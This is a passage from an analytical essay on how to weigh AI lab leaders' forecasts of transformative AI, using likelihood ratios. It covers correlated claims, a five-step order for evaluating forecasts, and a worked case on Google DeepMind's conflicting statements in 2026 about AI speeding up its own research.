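If ten lab leaders all say "near", applying the ratio of 1.19 once for each of them can overstate the evidence. The combined ratio would be about 5.6, enough to raise a probability of 30% to 70%. Ten weak statements would then count for more than the forecast of the person with no stake.

That calculation assumes the leaders' claims are independent, meaning that once we know whether the breakthrough is near, one leader's claim doesn't help us predict another's. Lab leaders' claims aren't independent, because they court the same investors, compete for the same staff and react to each other's announcements. In the summer of 2026 Altman said that we were now in the singularity, and his rival Musk said the same. Anthropic said that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human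 history is here* (2026). Rivals can make similar claims without colluding, because once one company has told investors that the singularity has begun, its competitors lose by sounding less excited.

If nine leaders repeat the tenth, their combined likelihood ratio is still 1.19, and the listener's probability should rise only from 30% to 34%. A shared motive can make their agreement even weaker evidence. For example, the ten might form their private opinions independently, under the same model as before, while a single outside pressure, such as a booming market for AI shares, decides whether they all promote or all speak frankly. If they promote three times out of four, the chance that all ten say "near" is 75%, plus a quarter of the chance that ten frank leaders would agree. Ten frank leaders would all say "near" about 11% of the time if transformative AI were near, and almost never if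 it were not. The totals are about 78% if it is near and 75% if it is not, a ratio of 1.04, which raises the listener's 30% only to 31%.

If the same pressure acts on all leaders, a forecast shared by ten of them is weaker evidence than a forecast from one, because their unanimity is itself a sign of that pressure. Real forecasts presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, since leaders see different unreleased models.

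A joint statement is easier to weigh. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, reproduces one whose backers include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It contains the sentence "The world's leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research" and an argument that the world may need the option to buy time. Someone who wanted that option could sign without having thought hard about the word "close". All the signatories approved the same text, so a listener should count it as roughly one forecast, however many people signed.

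### An order of work

Discounting is the easiest part of weighing a forecast, which is a good reason to leave it until last. A listener who begins with the speaker's motives will often stop there. This order avoids that:

1. Fix the claim. Write down what is supposed to exist, by when and with what probability.
2. Find the stake, including anything the speaker would gain from the opposite answer.
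3. Look for evidence that anyone can check without trusting the speaker.
4. Compare the forecast with those of people who know about as much and lack the stake.
5. Discount whatever still depends on the speaker's word, using the likelihood ratio.

If a leader backs a claim with a computer-checked proof, a listener who examines the evidence first will accept the proof before considering how much to discount the claim for the leader's incentives. If the claim is too vague to state precisely, nobody can say how likely the leader would be to make it if it were false, so the listener can't compare that with how likely the leader would be to make it if it were true.

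### Google DeepMind in October and November 2026

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its better models and faster releases, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). The lab seems to have contradicted itself within seven weeks.

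Part of the conflict disappears once each claim is stated precisely. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps people build the next model, and Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that he considered human oversight essential. The October finding covered the whole research process. AI could greatly speed up writing and debugging code without speeding up the whole process, if researchers then spent longer waiting for chips.

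"No significant acceleration" is also weak evidence that progress hasn't sped up. According to iXBT, DeepMind tracks its progress with an index of 92 tests, which rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April and by 0.118 after, about 30% faster. DeepMind called the difference statistically insignificant, meaning that chance could explain it. But half a year of data is too little to show whether a 30% speed-up is real.

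The two accounts still disagree about causes. In October, DeepMind credited Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave AI a large share of the credit for the Gemini 4 models. In Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he also traces much of the improvement to decisions DeepMind had made six or seven months before. Those months fall largely within the period the October index covered, so later progress cannot explain the whole disagreement.

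Kavukcuoglu has an obvious stake in his forecast. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Xataka reports that fear of this spending had wiped half a trillion dollars off Alphabet's market value in one day that autumn. Kavukcuoglu had been in the job only since August, when Google reorganised the lab to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader* reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had been urging staff to move faster since April.

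The October report's authors also had a stake in its findings, though it looks at first like a statement against interest. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its "most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies" for models that reach critical thresholds, and two of those thresholds concern AI that automates or accelerates AI research. Finding no significant speed-up kept Argon below both and gave supporters of Khanna's bill less evidence to cite.

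On the other hand, the authors contradicted Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who said in a video the company published the same week that it was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports this remark alongside a more cautious one from Pichai. Employees who only wanted to help the sales pitch would have written something closer to what Brin said.

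Outsiders can check very little of this. The index is internal, and the assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior staff, whose views are not independent because they share an employer. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found that elsewhere in the report Google changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always won. He also warns that broad judgements like this one work only at a company that takes safety seriously. Still, the report contains specific figures that will be awkward for Google if later ones don't fit. About 88% of code changes needed human correction, and the share of proposed changes that staff handed entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Kavukcuoglu gave no comparable detail.

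Some of Google's other evidence is public but hard to interpret. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, which is fast. But it had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June and then abandoned it, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, so the autumn releases may include work that would otherwise have appeared in the summer. Pichai has said that in Argon's first four weeks engineers submitted 30% more code changes and had to reverse a third fewer. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* points out that these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AI. They also cover only code, which is one part of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard measures of how far AI has automated AI research and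 what follows from it, which would make disputes like this much shorter if every lab published them.

Evidence from people without Google's stake doesn't help much yet. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives about a 31% chance that Google will report crossing its research thresholds before the end of 2027, but this partly predicts what Google will choose to report. However, METR found a large speed-up at Anthropic, which makes one at Google more plausible.

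The reader can now discount for the speaker's incentives, starting with a 50% probability that AI has substantially sped up DeepMind's research as a whole. If that claim is true, the October report might still find no significant speed-up 40% of the time, because the data were thin and the thresholds were inconvenient. If it is false, the report would find none perhaps 90% of the time, for a likelihood ratio of 0.44. Kavukcuoglu might credit self-improvement 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% if it is false, for a ratio of 1.5. Together, the two ratios lower the probability from 50% to 40%.

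All four percentages are guesses, and other people will prefer different ones, but the 40% matters most. Someone who overlooked the thresholds and took the report for a pure statement against interest might change it to 10% and end up at 14%. Finding the report's hidden stake affects the result more than anything in the interview, where the motive was obvious from the start.

### What insiders know

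The strongest reason not to discount lab leaders' forecasts is that they know things outsiders don't. 80,000 Hours accepts that company leaders want to hype their work, but argues that nobody should ignore them, because they know the most about the next systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It guesses that they may be only a few years too optimistic.

The worked example already allows for inside knowledge, since the leader's private opinion was better than the forecaster's. The trouble is how little promotion it takes to cancel that advantage. If m is the chance that a leader who privately doubts the breakthrough will call it near anyway, the likelihood ratio of "near" is:

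(0.8 + 0.2m) / (0.2 + 0.8m)

A leader who is always frank has a ratio of 4, compared with the forecaster's 3. The leader's ratio falls to 3 when m reaches 0.09, so a leader who talks up the breakthrough against their own judgement more than about one time in eleven is a worse guide than the less knowledgeable forecaster, who gains nothing from the claim.

Insiders also disagree with one another, so a listener who decides to trust them still has to choose which ones. Pichai and Brin gave quite different impressions of the same company in the same month. Hindustan Times reports that most of the researchers interviewed by the firm Gladstone AI, including some at Anthropic and DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement to emerge within three to 12 months. iDNES.cz reports that Google's staff could not agree on whether Argon was as good as its test scores. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers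 and colleagues, describes the same split among observers of the field. Some take the growing use of AI in the labs as a sign that full automation of research is coming, and others see it as a mundane extension of what came before.

Insiders know the near future of their own projects best. An unreleased model is good evidence about the next six months, but a five-year forecast depends on obstacles nobody has met yet. Hassabis's nearly accurate forecast about a Millennium problem, for example, concerned his own lab's work. It makes sense to give a high likelihood ratio to a leader's claims of that sort and a much lower one to their claims about AGI.

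Leaders can earn more credit for what they know by predicting results that outsiders can check within months, and by admitting in public when progress is slow. For example, a listener might think there is a 30% chance that transformative AI is near, and an 80% chance that a leader would say it is near even if it weren't. If the leader's record persuaded the listener to lower that 80% to 40%, hearing the leader say "near" would raise the listener's estimate that it is near from 30% to 50%.
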